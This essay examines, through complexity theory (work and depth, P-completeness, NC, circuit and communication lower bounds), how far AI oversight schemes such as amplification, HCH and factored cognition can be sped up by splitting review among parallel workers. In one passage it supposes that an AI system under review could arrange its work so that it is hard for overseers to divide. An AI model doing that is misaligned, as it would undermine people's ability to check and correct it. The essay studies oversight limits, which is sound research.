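# Inherently sequential computation and the limits of splitting oversight into parallel subtasks

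## What it means to split oversight into parallel parts

Overseeing an AI system means judging its answers and actions well enough to correct it or train it to do better. For many tasks, one person can do this directly, such as by checking whether the system labelled a picture correctly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that no one person can judge directly as "beyond human scale", and gives as examples economic policy, research at the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network. Nobody can take in all the relevant material alone, and the results may take years to appear.

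Large audits and engineering projects are usually divided among many people. Several proposals for overseeing AI take the same approach, breaking a hard question into many small ones, giving each to a separate person or model, and combining the answers. With enough reviewers working at the same time, a review that would take one person a month might take a morning. The time saved is limited, however, when some pieces can begin only after others have finished. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and other resources problems need, gives reasons to think that for some problems, no way of dividing the work can remove this waiting.

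### Trees of small tasks

Christiano and colleagues break down the task of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The top question, which design is better, splits into comparing their usefulness, comparing their cost and searching for risks. Usefulness splits into the needs of particular groups of riders, forecasts of capacity and use, and general performance, which splits again into delays, speeds and last-mile costs. Workers answer the smallest questions. Wherever a question was split, someone decides how to weigh the answers to its parts and passes the result up. This structure is called a decomposition tree, and each worker's bounded task within it is a node.

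Amplification means strengthening an overseer by letting it delegate subquestions to copies or models of itself. In the paper's notation, H is a human expert, X is the AI model in training, and Amplify^H(X) is the team of H and several copies of X. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions one after another, and then answers the original question. X learns to predict what the team would answer. The improved X replaces the old one as assistant and the cycle repeats, so only one level of the tree of subquestions runs at a time. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

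The idealised limit of amplification is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post first published in January 2016, defines it using a person called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. One reader asked how this ever stops. It stops if, as another reader suggested, Hugh answers whatever he can and splits only the questions that are too complicated, because the pieces then shrink until somebody can answer them directly.

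The research organisation Ought turned the idea into a project. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which readers imagine the questions they could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, and then imagine delegating up to 100 tasks during that time to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. This is one step of amplification. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer alone adds 2,500 hours of thinking. Ought uses "factored cognition" for any mechanism that breaks reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The term also refers to the hypothesis that many short, separate pieces of thinking can be combined to do difficult thinking.

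Both thought experiments leave out elapsed time. Ought's copies are so fast that their answers appear immediately. In HCH, time has to freeze for each person while the people below them work, as Rafael Harth points out in a comment on Christiano's post. Leaving out time is harmless if the aim is to learn what such a tree could ever figure out, but it hides how long the tree would take. Another commenter, cousin_it, proposed a limited version with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. A full tree of that shape holds 1,111,111,111 people. If everyone sends out all ten queries at once, the top answer arrives after ten days. But if each query depends on the answer to the previous one, only one person works at a time, and the same tree needs about three million years.

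Christiano and colleagues recognized this issue but did not consider it a problem for their purpose. They write that copies of X can run one after another, so tasks that are "inherently difficult to parallelize" hamper human teams but not Amplify^H(X). This is reasonable when the copies are fast software and the goal is a training signal, but less so when the nodes are people or when an AI system is waiting for approval before it acts.

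### Work, depth and the number of workers

Two quantities govern how far extra workers help. Work is the total number of steps in a computation, whoever carries them out. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before (many textbooks call it the span). A set of course notes, Princeton's *Scheduling Parallel Computations*, illustrates them with a diagram like this one, where each letter is a job lasting one time slot, and a job can start only when the jobs linked to it from above have finished:

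```
            a
          /   \
        b       g
       / \     / \
      c   d   h   i
       \ /     \ /
        e       j
          \   /
            f
```

The work is 10. The depth is 5, because a, b, c, e and f must follow one another. Parallel time, the number of slots needed when many workers act at once, is therefore at least 5 with this method. With two workers it is at least 6, since a and f each leave one worker idle. A careless order takes 7. If the workers do e and h together in the fourth slot, then i, j and f remain and must be done one at a time.

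Seven is not much worse than six, and that holds quite generally. In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved a bound that people now usually quote in this form, for work W, depth D and p workers:

parallel time ≤ W/p + D

Brent's own version is slightly tighter, D + (W − D)/p. Lecture slides from Stony Brook University, which credit Graham (1968) as well as Brent, give a short proof for any schedule that never leaves a worker idle while a task is ready. All p workers can be busy in at most W/p time slots before the work runs out. In every other slot at least one worker is idle, so every available task must be under way, and the longest remaining chain gets one step shorter. That can happen at most D times.

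If a review has 1,000 subtasks of ten minutes each, 200 reviewers and a depth of 5, the bound gives 1,000/200 + 5 = 10 slots, so the review takes at most 100 minutes. With 1,000 reviewers it takes at most an hour. If the same 1,000 subtasks form a single chain, the depth is 1,000 and the review takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, however many reviewers there are, because only one can work at a time.

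Real teams are somewhat slower than the bound implies. Brent was writing about arithmetic on computers and left out the time for fetching data, storing results and passing messages between processors. People lose time whenever they hand a half-finished analysis to one another, and they lose the most when the chain is long.

Amdahl's law is an older and coarser statement of the same limit. If a fraction s of a job has to run serially and the rest divides perfectly among N workers, the job runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times faster. As N grows, this speedup approaches 1/s. Suppose the person in charge of a review needs a tenth of the total effort to read everyone's findings and decide. Then 200 assistants make the review about 9.6 times faster, and no number of assistants makes it more than ten times faster.

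Amdahl (1967) argued without equations, from the behaviour of the computers of the day, which spent about 40% of their executed instructions on data-management housekeeping that appeared sequential. Amdahl estimated that even after generous improvements, this overhead would limit the gain from parallel machines to five to seven times. In a note printed with a 2007 reprint, Justin Rattner of Intel added that the serial share can become negligible when the problem grows along with the machine. Similarly, a longer document gives more reviewers something useful to do, but it does not shorten an existing chain of sequential steps.

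### When a shallower method exists

So far, depth has been a property of a particular way of doing a job, and another way may be shallower. One of the toy tasks on which Christiano and colleagues tested amplification shows how much the method can matter. (A hand-written program played the part of H, so the experiment didn't test whether people can decompose real problems.) The task is to find where an item ends up after many applications of a rule that shuffles 64 items, sending each to a definite place. To apply the rule 32 times, the program finds where the item is after 16 applications, then where 16 more would take it from there. Each of these questions is split in half again, and after five halvings every question is a single look-up.

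A task can be split into very small pieces that still have to be done in sequence. Here the pieces are about as small as they could be, but the second half of every question has to wait for the answer to the first half, so the 32 look-ups must happen one after another. The computation therefore has a depth of at least 32, even though the tree is only five levels high.

In this case, 64 workers, one per item, can shorten the wait. They first work out, all at the same time, where each item goes after two applications. They use that table to build the table for four applications, then eight, and reach the table for 32 after five rounds. Filling in 320 entries instead of doing 32 look-ups is ten times the work, but it takes five steps instead of 32.

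Complexity theorists use two classes to ask whether every problem that one computer can solve in reasonable time has some such trick. P contains the yes-or-no problems that one computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input, meaning that the steps grow like n² or n³ and not like 2ⁿ. NC contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in parallel in time polynomial in the *logarithm* of the input length. For an input of length one million, the logarithm is about 20 and its square is about 400. The name is short for "Nick's Class", after Nick Pippenger, who studied circuits of this kind in the 1970s.

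Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, explain the idea with sorting. To sort n items, n² processors, one for every pair, make all the comparisons at once. An item's place in the sorted list is the number of comparisons it won, which processors can add up in a tree, first in pairs, then in pairs of pairs. For 1,000 items, the adding takes ten rounds, but the method needs a million processors, which is a reason for caution in applying NC directly to human reviewers. Membership in NC shows that a problem can be solved without a long chain of dependent steps, but not that enough workers are available to solve it that way.

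Every problem in NC is also in P, because one computer can do all the processors' work in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. Greenlaw and colleagues call a problem inherently sequential if it is in P but has no such fast parallel method, and in 1995 they knew of no problem that anyone had proved to be inherently sequential. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) still assumes that such problems exist, though this assumption is widely held. Much of the case for it rests on the P-complete problems. They are in P, and if any one of them had a fast parallel method, every problem in P would have one.

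Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to distinguish "wide" jobs from "deep" ones. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but the stack is wide because a solver can fill many blanks independently, while the hard puzzle is deep because each blank depends on others. Two of their caveats matter for oversight. Inherent seriality concerns the general case of a problem, so a parallel method may still handle most of the instances that come up in practice. It may also give an approximate answer that is good enough.

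### Finding, checking and splitting

An overseer needs to know whether an answer can be checked in parallel, as well as whether it can be found in parallel, because the AI system has often already found one. Suppose that whoever carried out the earlier chain of 1,000 ten-minute subtasks kept a trace, a written record of every step. If checking a step takes no longer than doing it, 200 reviewers can check five steps each, all starting at once from the recorded intermediate results. Checking then takes at most 50 minutes plus the time to collect the verdicts, compared with about 167 hours for the original chain. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides, aims to require far less checking.

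A short chain does not guarantee that the job can be split into pieces small enough for one overseer. When asked what the ten-level tree of one-day thinkers could achieve, paulfchristiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers to stored material, but conceded that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. If that is the real obstacle, the tree's ability to finish in ten days makes little difference, because no single thinker has enough time to develop the understanding required.

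How easily one worker can take over from another depends largely on the size of the state, the information that one step must pass to the next. In the shuffling task, the state is the name of one item, and a worker who knows nothing else can continue from it. In a long proof or a large program, the state may be most of what earlier workers established, and a reviewer with ten minutes could spend all of that time reading it.

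## Evidence from reductions: problems believed impossible to parallelise

Nobody has proved that any problem is inherently sequential, so most of the evidence comes from comparing problems. A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast method for B also gives a fast method for A, because we can translate an instance of A and solve the result. So if experts have searched for decades for a fast parallel method for A without finding one, they have reason to doubt that B has one.

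The translation must be shallow. Greenlaw and colleagues explain that the argument fails if the reduction may take a long sequential computation. The translator could then solve A outright and pick an instance of B with the matching answer, so solving B would add nothing. A problem in P counts as P-complete only if every problem in P reduces to it by a shallow translation.

Stephen Cook found the first P-complete problem in 1973, while asking how much memory the problems in P need. The connection with parallel computing came later, apparently in a dissertation by Leslie Goldschlager.

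### Turning a program into a circuit

The standard P-complete problem is the circuit value problem, which Richard Ladner introduced and proved complete in 1975. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate takes one or two values, 1 for true or 0 for false, and puts out one value. The problem supplies a circuit and its inputs, and asks whether the output is 1. Here is a small case, worked level by level:

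```
Inputs     x1 = 1    x2 = 0    x3 = 1    x4 = 1

Level 1    g1 = x1 AND x2 = 0
           g2 = x2 OR x3  = 1
           g3 = NOT x4    = 0
Level 2    g4 = g1 OR g2  = 1
           g5 = g2 AND g3 = 0
Level 3    g6 = g4 OR g5  = 1
Level 4    g7 = g6 AND g2 = 1    (output)
```

The work is 7 and the depth is 4. Three workers can share level 1, but after that the extra workers help little. If x3 were 0, g2 would also become 0, and the change would pass through g4 and g6 to the output.

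This circuit has a shortcut. Whenever g2 is 1, so are g4, g6 and g7, and whenever g2 is 0, g7 is 0. The output always equals g2, so somebody who noticed this could stop after one gate. Large circuits may contain shortcuts too, but P-completeness is evidence that no shallow method gives the right answer for *every* circuit.

Evaluating circuits is as hard as anything in P because the run of any program can be drawn as a circuit. The usual proof uses a Turing machine, a very simple computer with a tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step the head can move by at most one cell, and the machine can change its internal state, of which it has a small fixed number. Write out the whole tape after every step, each row below the last, and the run becomes a grid. Each square of the grid records the symbol in that cell, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's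 internal state. All of this depends on only three squares in the row above, since the head cannot have come from further away:

```
after step i-1     [cell j-1]   [cell j]   [cell j+1]
                            \       |       /
after step i                    [cell j]
```

A small cluster of gates can therefore compute each square. Copying that cluster to every position and connecting each copy to the three above it produces a circuit whose output is the program's answer. Greenlaw and colleagues count 138 gates per square for a machine with 3 symbols and 10 internal states. A run of 1,000 steps fills a grid of about a million squares, so its circuit has about 138 million gates. Workers can draw all the squares at once, without running the program, because the wiring is the same everywhere. The translation therefore needs little sequential work, although the depth of the resulting circuit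 grows in proportion to the number of steps in the run.

A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would thus speed up every polynomial-time program. Greenlaw and colleagues doubt that such a method exists, partly because of experience with compilers, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. In 1995, compilers that tried to automatically parallelise ordinary programs usually made them 5 to 10 times faster, and in rare cases 50 times faster. These compilers seldom changed the order in which a program computed its intermediate results, but such a general method would have to change it radically.

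### Chains of if-then rules

The P-complete problem closest to everyday reasoning is working out what follows from a set of if-then rules. Logicians call these rules Horn clauses. Each has one conclusion and any number of conditions, all of which must hold. Suppose reviewers want to know whether an intruder could take over the computers of a software company's customers. They know that the intruder has a contractor's password, that the company's build server accepts remote logins, and that customers install updates automatically. They also have four rules:

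1. If the intruder has the password and the server accepts remote logins, the intruder controls the server.
2. If the intruder controls the server, the intruder can read the key that signs updates.
3. If the intruder controls the server and can read the key, the intruder can publish a tampered update.
4. If the intruder can publish a tampered update and customers install updates automatically, the intruder controls the customers' computers.

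Only rule 1 applies at the start. Each rule's conclusion allows the next rule to apply, so reaching the answer takes four rounds. Four reviewers with one rule each would be no faster than one reviewer with all four, because only one of them could work at a time.

Any circuit can be rewritten as rules of this sort. An AND gate g with inputs a and b becomes the rule "if a and b, then g". An OR gate becomes two rules, "if a, then g" and "if b, then g". NOT gates are harder because their output depends on whether an input is false, and rules can only add facts. Goldschlager handled this in circuits by carrying both each value and its negation. The equivalent here is to have separate facts for "a is true" and "a is false", which a NOT gate swaps. Deriving the consequences of rules is therefore P-complete, even when no rule has more than two conditions. Cook's original problem from 1973 already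 had this form. In it, an item is admissible if it is on a starting list or if some rule derives it from two admissible items.

If every rule has only one condition, the difficulty disappears. Each rule is then an arrow from one fact to another, and the problem is to find whether a path of arrows leads from a known fact to the target. Computer scientists call this graph reachability. With 1,000 possible facts, workers can make a table of all million pairs and mark those connected by one arrow. They then mark the pairs connected by paths of at most two arrows, then four, then eight, and after ten rounds they have covered every path. In each round they try all the possible halfway points for a pair at once, then combine the results in another ten or so steps. This method has low depth but takes a great deal of work, which researchers are still trying to reduce. FOCS's *Accepted Papers* (2026),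 the list for a leading theory conference, includes a low-depth method by Shimon Kogan and Merav Parter that is faster than filling in the whole table.

Halfway points help because workers can examine each path separately. A worker can check whether fact 700 leads to fact 900 without knowing what else follows from the rules. Two-condition rules do not allow this, because what follows from fact 700 depends on which other facts are already established. To prepare for every possibility, the worker would have to consider every set of established facts, and 1,000 facts have 2^1,000 such sets.

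### Other complete problems

Greenlaw and colleagues' catalogue of P-complete problems covers graphs, logic, geometry, games and other areas. It includes linear programming, which means choosing numbers that maximise some total subject to linear inequalities. Planners use it to allocate budgets and schedule deliveries. The inequalities w ≥ 0, w ≤ u, w ≤ v and w ≥ u + v − 1 encode an AND gate with inputs u and v, each 0 or 1, and output w. They force w to be 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Inequalities for the other gates are just as short, so solving the inequalities for all the gates together evaluates the circuit.

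Greedy selection can also be P-complete. Suppose a manager wants a review panel in which no two members have a conflict of interest. The manager goes down a numbered list and adds each person who has no conflict with anyone already on the panel. The resulting panel is called the lexicographically first maximal independent set. Each person on the list acts like a NOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when all its inputs are 0, because a person joins exactly when none of the earlier people they conflict with have joined. Since any circuit can be built from NOR gates alone, a suitable list of people and conflicts can imitate any circuit, and deciding whether a given person ends up on the panel is P-complete.

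A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update together, each according to its own value and its neighbours' values. Predicting one far ahead can be P-complete even when the rule is very simple. Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton whose rule is a table of eight cases. They base their argument on Rule 110's ability to run any program. The argument also requires that the slowdown be polynomial rather than exponential, which Neary and Woods proved in 2006. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare draws the same conclusion about the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, telling students there is "no good way to parallelize" it.

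Rule 90 also has eight cases, but it is easy to predict. Each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise 0. After two steps, the contributions from the middle cancel, so each cell depends in the same way on the cells two places to its left and right. After four steps it depends on the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. Six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps, therefore give the row after 1,000 steps. Rule 90 and Rule 110 have the same grid and the same kind of local dependence, so a long chain of local steps is not enough to make a problem inherently sequential.

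### Tasks that only look sequential

Two long numbers can be added largely in parallel, although the task seems to require working from right to left because each column needs the carry from the one before. In 47,368 + 52,635, for example, the carry from the last column travels to the front and gives 100,003. Each column can be classified before its incoming carry is known. If its two digits add up to 10 or more, it always sends on a carry. If they add up to 8 or less, it never does. If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on whatever it receives. Two neighbouring columns can then merge into a block with a single label. The block takes the left column's label, unless that column only passes carries on, in which case it takes the right column's label. Blocks merge into larger blocks in the same way, and for 1,000 digits, ten rounds of merging are enough to determine whether a carry comes out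 at the front. A second pass of about the same length gives the carry into every column.

The same method works for any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once, in order, and remembers only which of a few states it is in. For example, reviewers might have to check a 1,024-page log to see whether an AI agent ever deleted a file without approval, where each approval covers one deletion. While reading, a reviewer has to remember only whether an approval is open, none is open, or a violation has already happened. With one reviewer per page, all 1,024 can start at once without waiting for earlier pages, because each can report which of these three states their page would end in for each state it could start in.

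Suppose one page contains an approval and the next a deletion. The first reviewer reports that an approval is open at the end of the page, whether or not one was open at the start. The second reports that the deletion uses up an open approval if there is one, and is a violation otherwise. Combining the two reports shows that the pages leave no approval open and add no violation. Ten rounds of combining neighbouring reports settle the question for the whole log. Researchers call this technique parallel prefix, and Greenlaw and colleagues explain that it works because the machine carries so little information forward that workers can try every state it might be in halfway through.

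Formulas allow a similar trick. A formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate, so it is shaped like a tree. It may still have hundreds of gates in a single chain. Teams can shorten the evaluation by cutting out a branch that holds between a third and two thirds of the inputs, which is always possible when gates have at most two inputs. One team evaluates the branch while two others evaluate the rest, one as if the branch had given 1 and the other as if it had given 0. Once the branch's value is known, they keep the result that fits. Every team cuts up its own piece in the same way, so a formula with 1,000 inputs needs only about 17 layers of cuts. Wikipedia's *Circuit value problem* places formula evaluation in the shallowest standard level of NC, where depth grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Brent's 1974 paper, the source of the scheduling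 bound, also showed that arithmetic formulas with n inputs take only about 4 log₂ n steps given enough processors, or about 40 steps for 1,000 inputs.

A worker in a decomposition tree could do something similar when a subquestion has a yes-or-no answer, by preparing one answer for "yes" and another for "no" while the subquestion is still open. But in a general circuit, gates share one another's results, and a cut may go through many wires. Cutting three wires requires eight teams, one for each combination of values, and cutting 1,000 requires 2^1,000.

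For circuits that add and multiply numbers, shared results need not be an obstacle. Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff (1983) proved that what matters is the degree of the polynomial the circuit computes, meaning the largest number of factors multiplied together in any one term. If the circuit has C gates and degree d, an equivalent circuit of polynomial size has a depth of at most a constant times

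log d × (log C + log d)

Their method finds the gates at which the degree first exceeds half the total, and rewrites the output as a sum of products of pieces with at most half the degree. Repeating this on each piece reduces the degree to 1 after about log d rounds. For a million gates and degree 1,000, the expression comes to about 10 × (20 + 10) = 300. Squaring a number 1,000 times takes only 1,000 gates but has degree 2^1,000, so log d is 1,000 and the theorem offers no improvement on doing the squarings one after another. Some time-lock puzzles depend on repeated squaring being slow.

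### Why the size of the state matters

These shortcuts all describe what a long stretch of the computation would do from any starting state, before the actual one is known. This is practical only if the description is short. The simplest description is a table with one entry for every possible state.

Take a computation that applies the same rule 1,024 times to a state of 20 bits. Such a state has 2^20 possible values, or about a million. With the doubling tables from the shuffling task, workers can cover all 1,024 steps in ten rounds. The depth has fallen from 1,024 to 10, but the work has grown about ten thousand times, from 1,024 steps to over ten million look-ups. The cost depends much more on the size of the state than on the number of steps:

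| Size of state | Entries in the table | Look-ups to cover 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 64 | 640 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | about 11 trillion |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^301 | impossible |

Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles the number of rounds, from 10 to 20, but adding just one bit to the state doubles the size of the table. At 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

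The fastest known parallel method for running arbitrary Turing machines has the same weakness. Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa showed that a run of T steps can be done in about √T parallel steps. The method tabulates everything the machine could do in √T steps, then jumps ahead √T steps at a time. In a run of a million steps, each jump covers 1,000 steps. The head can move about 1,000 cells in either direction during a jump, so the table needs an entry for every possible content of that stretch of tape. Greenlaw and colleagues add that with a realistic number of processors, the known versions of this method speed up the run only by a constant factor.

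A large state does not always prevent flattening. A row of 1,000 cells in Rule 90 is a 1,000-bit state, but the rule is linear, so each cell's effect on later rows can be worked out separately and the effects added up. A table of 1,000 × 1,000 entries fully describes the combined effect of any number of steps. Running totals can also be flattened, since a reviewer can sum one part of the accounts without knowing the balance so far. A computation is hard to flatten when it has a large state and a rule that mixes the parts of that state in ways nobody knows how to summarise.

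Human review probably often falls into this category. The reviewers of the log could divide the work because only one of three possibilities passed from each page to the next. With a 1,000-page argument, nobody can prepare a verdict on page 600 for every possible version of the first 599 pages, so without a trace to start from, the reviewer of page 600 has to wait until the earlier pages have been reviewed.

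### What a reduction leaves open

A P-complete problem is inherently sequential if and only if P differs from NC, but complexity theorists have proved separations of this kind only for restricted models of parallel computation.

Completeness also concerns the worst case, and a reduction can produce very strange instances. The maximum flow problem is to find how much can move through a network of pipes with limited capacities. In the reduction that Greenlaw and colleagues describe, the capacities double from gate to gate, so a circuit of 1,000 gates produces a network in which one pipe has about 2^1,000 times the capacity of another. A fast parallel method that uses random choices has long existed for networks whose capacities are small whole numbers. Linear programming is also much easier to parallelise when each inequality has at most two variables.

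Work that is unusually hard to divide may not be so rare in oversight. Average-case results are reassuring only when nobody with a stake in the outcome selects the cases, and an AI system under review could choose a form that is hard to divide if it has some control over how its work is laid out. Training could also push it towards such a form without anybody intending this.

Sometimes the difficulty comes from insisting on one particular answer. Finding the manager's greedy panel is P-complete, but a fast parallel method can find a panel without conflicts to which nobody else on the list can be added. Similarly, a standard method for packing bins takes items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room. It never uses many more than 11/9 of the smallest possible number of bins. Reproducing its packing is P-complete, yet a fast parallel method finds a different packing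 with the same guarantee. An overseer who wants the exact decision of a sequential procedure may therefore have to wait much longer than one who will accept any good answer. Greenlaw and colleagues prove, however, that unless P equals NC, no fast parallel method can even estimate the size of the greedy panel to within a polynomial factor.

The order of the list also matters. Blelloch, Fineman and Shun (2012) proved that if the list is in random order, the greedy method itself almost always has a depth of at most about the square of the logarithm of the number of people, on any graph. Fischer and Noever (2018) improved this to the logarithm. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a line and each has a conflict only with the people next to them. If their numbers run from left to right, the greedy method decides about each person in turn. A line allows a shortcut, because only one bit passes from each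 person to the next, but a general network of conflicts has no such shortcut. If the numbers are random, each person waits only for neighbours with lower numbers, so a long wait requires a long stretch of people whose numbers happen to be in order. For any eight people in a row, the chance that their numbers rise steadily in a given direction is 1 in 40,320, and the chance that there is even one such stretch anywhere in the line, in either direction, is only about 5%.

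Finally, a problem can fall short of the very high standard set by NC and still benefit enormously from extra workers. Applying a set of rules about 1,000 possible facts never takes more than 1,000 rounds, even with a million rules, because each round except the last establishes at least one new fact. Another example is the "square" circuit, which has as many gates in each level as it has levels. A square circuit with a million gates has 1,000 levels of 1,000 gates, so 1,000 workers can evaluate it in 1,000 steps. Anne Condon showed that if the number of steps could be reduced by a factor that grows as a power of the circuit's size, every problem in P would allow some speedup of that kind. Evaluating square circuits is P-complete, so by the standard of NC it counts as inherently sequential. But if each gate were a ten-minute task for a person, one reviewer working without a break would need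 19 years, and 1,000 reviewers would need a week.

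## Lower bounds proved for restricted models of parallel work

Reductions show that a fast parallel method for one problem would give fast methods for many others, but they cannot rule that method out. To prove outright that a task needs many consecutive steps, researchers have had to restrict what the workers can do or see. They may forbid NOT gates, give each worker only part of the input, or let workers learn about the input only through rounds of questions.

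### Circuit depth as the length of a conversation

In 1990, Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson described a game that turns circuit depth into communication. Two players, Alice and Bob, both know a Boolean function f. Alice receives an input for which f is 0, and Bob receives an input for which f is 1. The inputs must differ somewhere, and the players have to agree on one position where they do. The number of bits they need to exchange in the worst case is exactly the smallest depth of any circuit for f. (The AND and OR gates have two inputs each. NOT gates appear only next to the inputs and don't count towards the depth.)

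Take f = (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4), which has a circuit of depth 2:

```
           AND              Alice's input:  1 0 0 0    f = 0
          /   \             Bob's input:    0 1 0 1    f = 1
        OR     OR
       /  \   /  \
     x1   x2 x3   x4
```

The players start at the output and walk down, staying on gates that are 0 for Alice and 1 for Bob. At an AND gate, Alice chooses the branch, because at least one of the gate's inputs is 0 for her. Here she sends one bit to say "right", because her x3 and x4 are both 0. This leads to an OR gate, where Bob chooses because at least one input is 1 for him. He sends one bit to say "x4", and they have found a position where their inputs differ.

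A conversation can also be turned back into a circuit, with each bit from Alice becoming an AND gate, each bit from Bob an OR gate, and each final answer an input or its negation. Proving that the players need many bits therefore proves that every circuit for f is deep. In the example, two bits are the minimum, because for each of the four positions some pair of inputs differs only there. The conversation therefore needs at least four possible endings, and a single bit allows only two.

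For a function that depends on all n of its inputs, the same argument gives a depth of at least log₂ n, or 20 for a million inputs. Better bounds are very hard to prove. *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* (Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known lower bounds on formula size for explicitly described functions are only about n³. A formula of depth d has at most 2^d inputs, counting repeats, so this gives a lower bound on depth of about 3 log₂ n. For a million inputs that is about 60, which is far too low to show that a problem is inherently sequential.

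### Circuits without NOT gates

Much stronger bounds are known for monotone circuits, which contain only AND and OR gates. These circuits can compute any function whose output never changes from 1 to 0 when an input changes from 0 to 1. Reachability is one such function, since adding an arrow to a graph never destroys a path.

In the monotone version of the game, the players must find a position where Alice has 0 and Bob has 1, and the reverse doesn't count. Suppose each player has a map of connections among the same 1,024 computers. An intruder can get from the entry machine to the database on Bob's map but not on Alice's, and the players must find a connection that is on Bob's map and missing from Alice's. Bob picks a path to the database and names the machine halfway along it, which takes 10 bits. Alice answers with one bit, saying whether the intruder can reach that machine on her map.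 If so, they continue with the second half of the path, and otherwise with the first half. After at most ten rounds and 110 bits, they are left with a single connection. On Alice's map, the intruder can reach the machine at the start of that connection but not the one at its end, so her map cannot contain it.

The corresponding circuit implements the doubling method for reachability in ten rounds of about ten steps each. Karchmer and Wigderson proved that no monotone circuit for reachability can be shallower by more than a constant factor, so the depth must grow like (log n)².

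NC has levels, with level i allowing a depth of about (log n)^i. In 1997, Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie proved that for monotone circuits, every level contains functions that the level below does not. They also found functions that have monotone circuits of polynomial size but require monotone depth that grows like a power of n. This proves the analogue of P ≠ NC for workers who can only combine positive findings. Their hard problem is close to Cook's original P-complete problem of deriving new items from pairs of items already derived.

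A depth lower bound for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, does not carry over to general circuits, because NOT gates can greatly reduce depth. Raz and Wigderson proved in 1992 that monotone circuits need a depth proportional to the number of people to decide whether everyone in a group can be paired off with a compatible partner. A shallower method uses subtraction. It fills a table with a random number for each compatible pair, with opposite signs on the two sides of the diagonal, and zeros everywhere else. It then computes the determinant, which is a sum of products with plus and minus signs. If no complete pairing exists, the terms always cancel to zero, and if one exists, the result is almost certainly not zero. Circuits can compute determinants in a depth of about (log n)². For 1,000 people, ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 instead of 1,000, and the gap widens quickly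 for larger groups.

### Two reviewers and one chain

In pointer chasing, the workers can compute anything, but each sees only half of the material. Suppose Alice has 2^20 emails (about a million) and Bob has the same number of log entries. Every email refers to one log entry, and every log entry refers to one email. Starting from a given log entry, they must follow eleven references and say whether the email they reach is in the first or second half of Alice's emails.

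If Bob speaks first, this is easy. He looks up the first reference and sends Alice its number, which takes 20 bits. She looks up the second and sends him its number. After ten messages totaling 200 bits, Bob can look up the eleventh reference himself.

Now suppose Alice has to speak first, and they can still send only ten messages. She doesn't know where the chain will enter her pile, so her first message is almost useless. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a short proof that any method that never makes mistakes then needs more than n/8 bits, where n is the number of items in each pile. Here n/8 is 131,072, whereas 200 bits were enough before. If they could send an eleventh message, Alice could start with a single arbitrary bit and they would finish with 201 bits.

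Viola's proof removes the messages one at a time. If the conversation totals at most n/8 bits, Alice's first message can mostly settle at most a quarter of her references. Bob's first reference could point almost anywhere, so it may well point to an email that her message left open. If it does, the players face the same problem with one fewer reference and one fewer message, and Bob now has to speak first without knowing where the chain will enter his pile. When this step has been repeated until no messages are left, a player has to state the answer while the reference that determines it is still open. The proof holds however much computation the players do, and it doesn't depend on P ≠ NC.

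Noam Nisan and Wigderson had proved a similar bound of n − k log n, up to a constant factor, for k references in the early 1990s. Viola's version removes the k log n term and is close to the best possible. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024) point out in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* that the players can skip the last message by announcing one bit about every item at the start. In the example, Bob would say for every log entry whether it refers to the first or second half of Alice's pile, which takes about a million bits.

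Accepting a small risk of error makes it cheaper to save a message. In a method by Nisan and Wigderson, the players pick 10n/k positions at random and tell each other all the references there. They then follow the chain as usual. As soon as it reaches one of these positions, they can skip a message, and the chance that it never does is less than 1 in 20,000. The cost compared with simply following the chain depends on its length:

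| References in the chain | Bits to follow the chain | Extra bits to save one message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | about 4.2 million |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | about 42,000 |

Proving that this method is nearly optimal took decades. In 2020, Amir Yehudayoff proved a lower bound of about n/k − k log n, which is useless for long chains because the subtracted term exceeds the rest. Mao and colleagues improved it to about n/k + k. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) proves the best current bound. With at most k − 1 messages, the players need at least about n/k + k log(n/k) bits, which nearly matches Nisan and Wigderson's method for chains of any length. The paper also proves that about k log(n/k) bits are necessary even with unlimited messages. Therefore, once a chain has more than about √n references, or 1,024 in the example, having one message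 fewer makes little difference to how many bits the players need.

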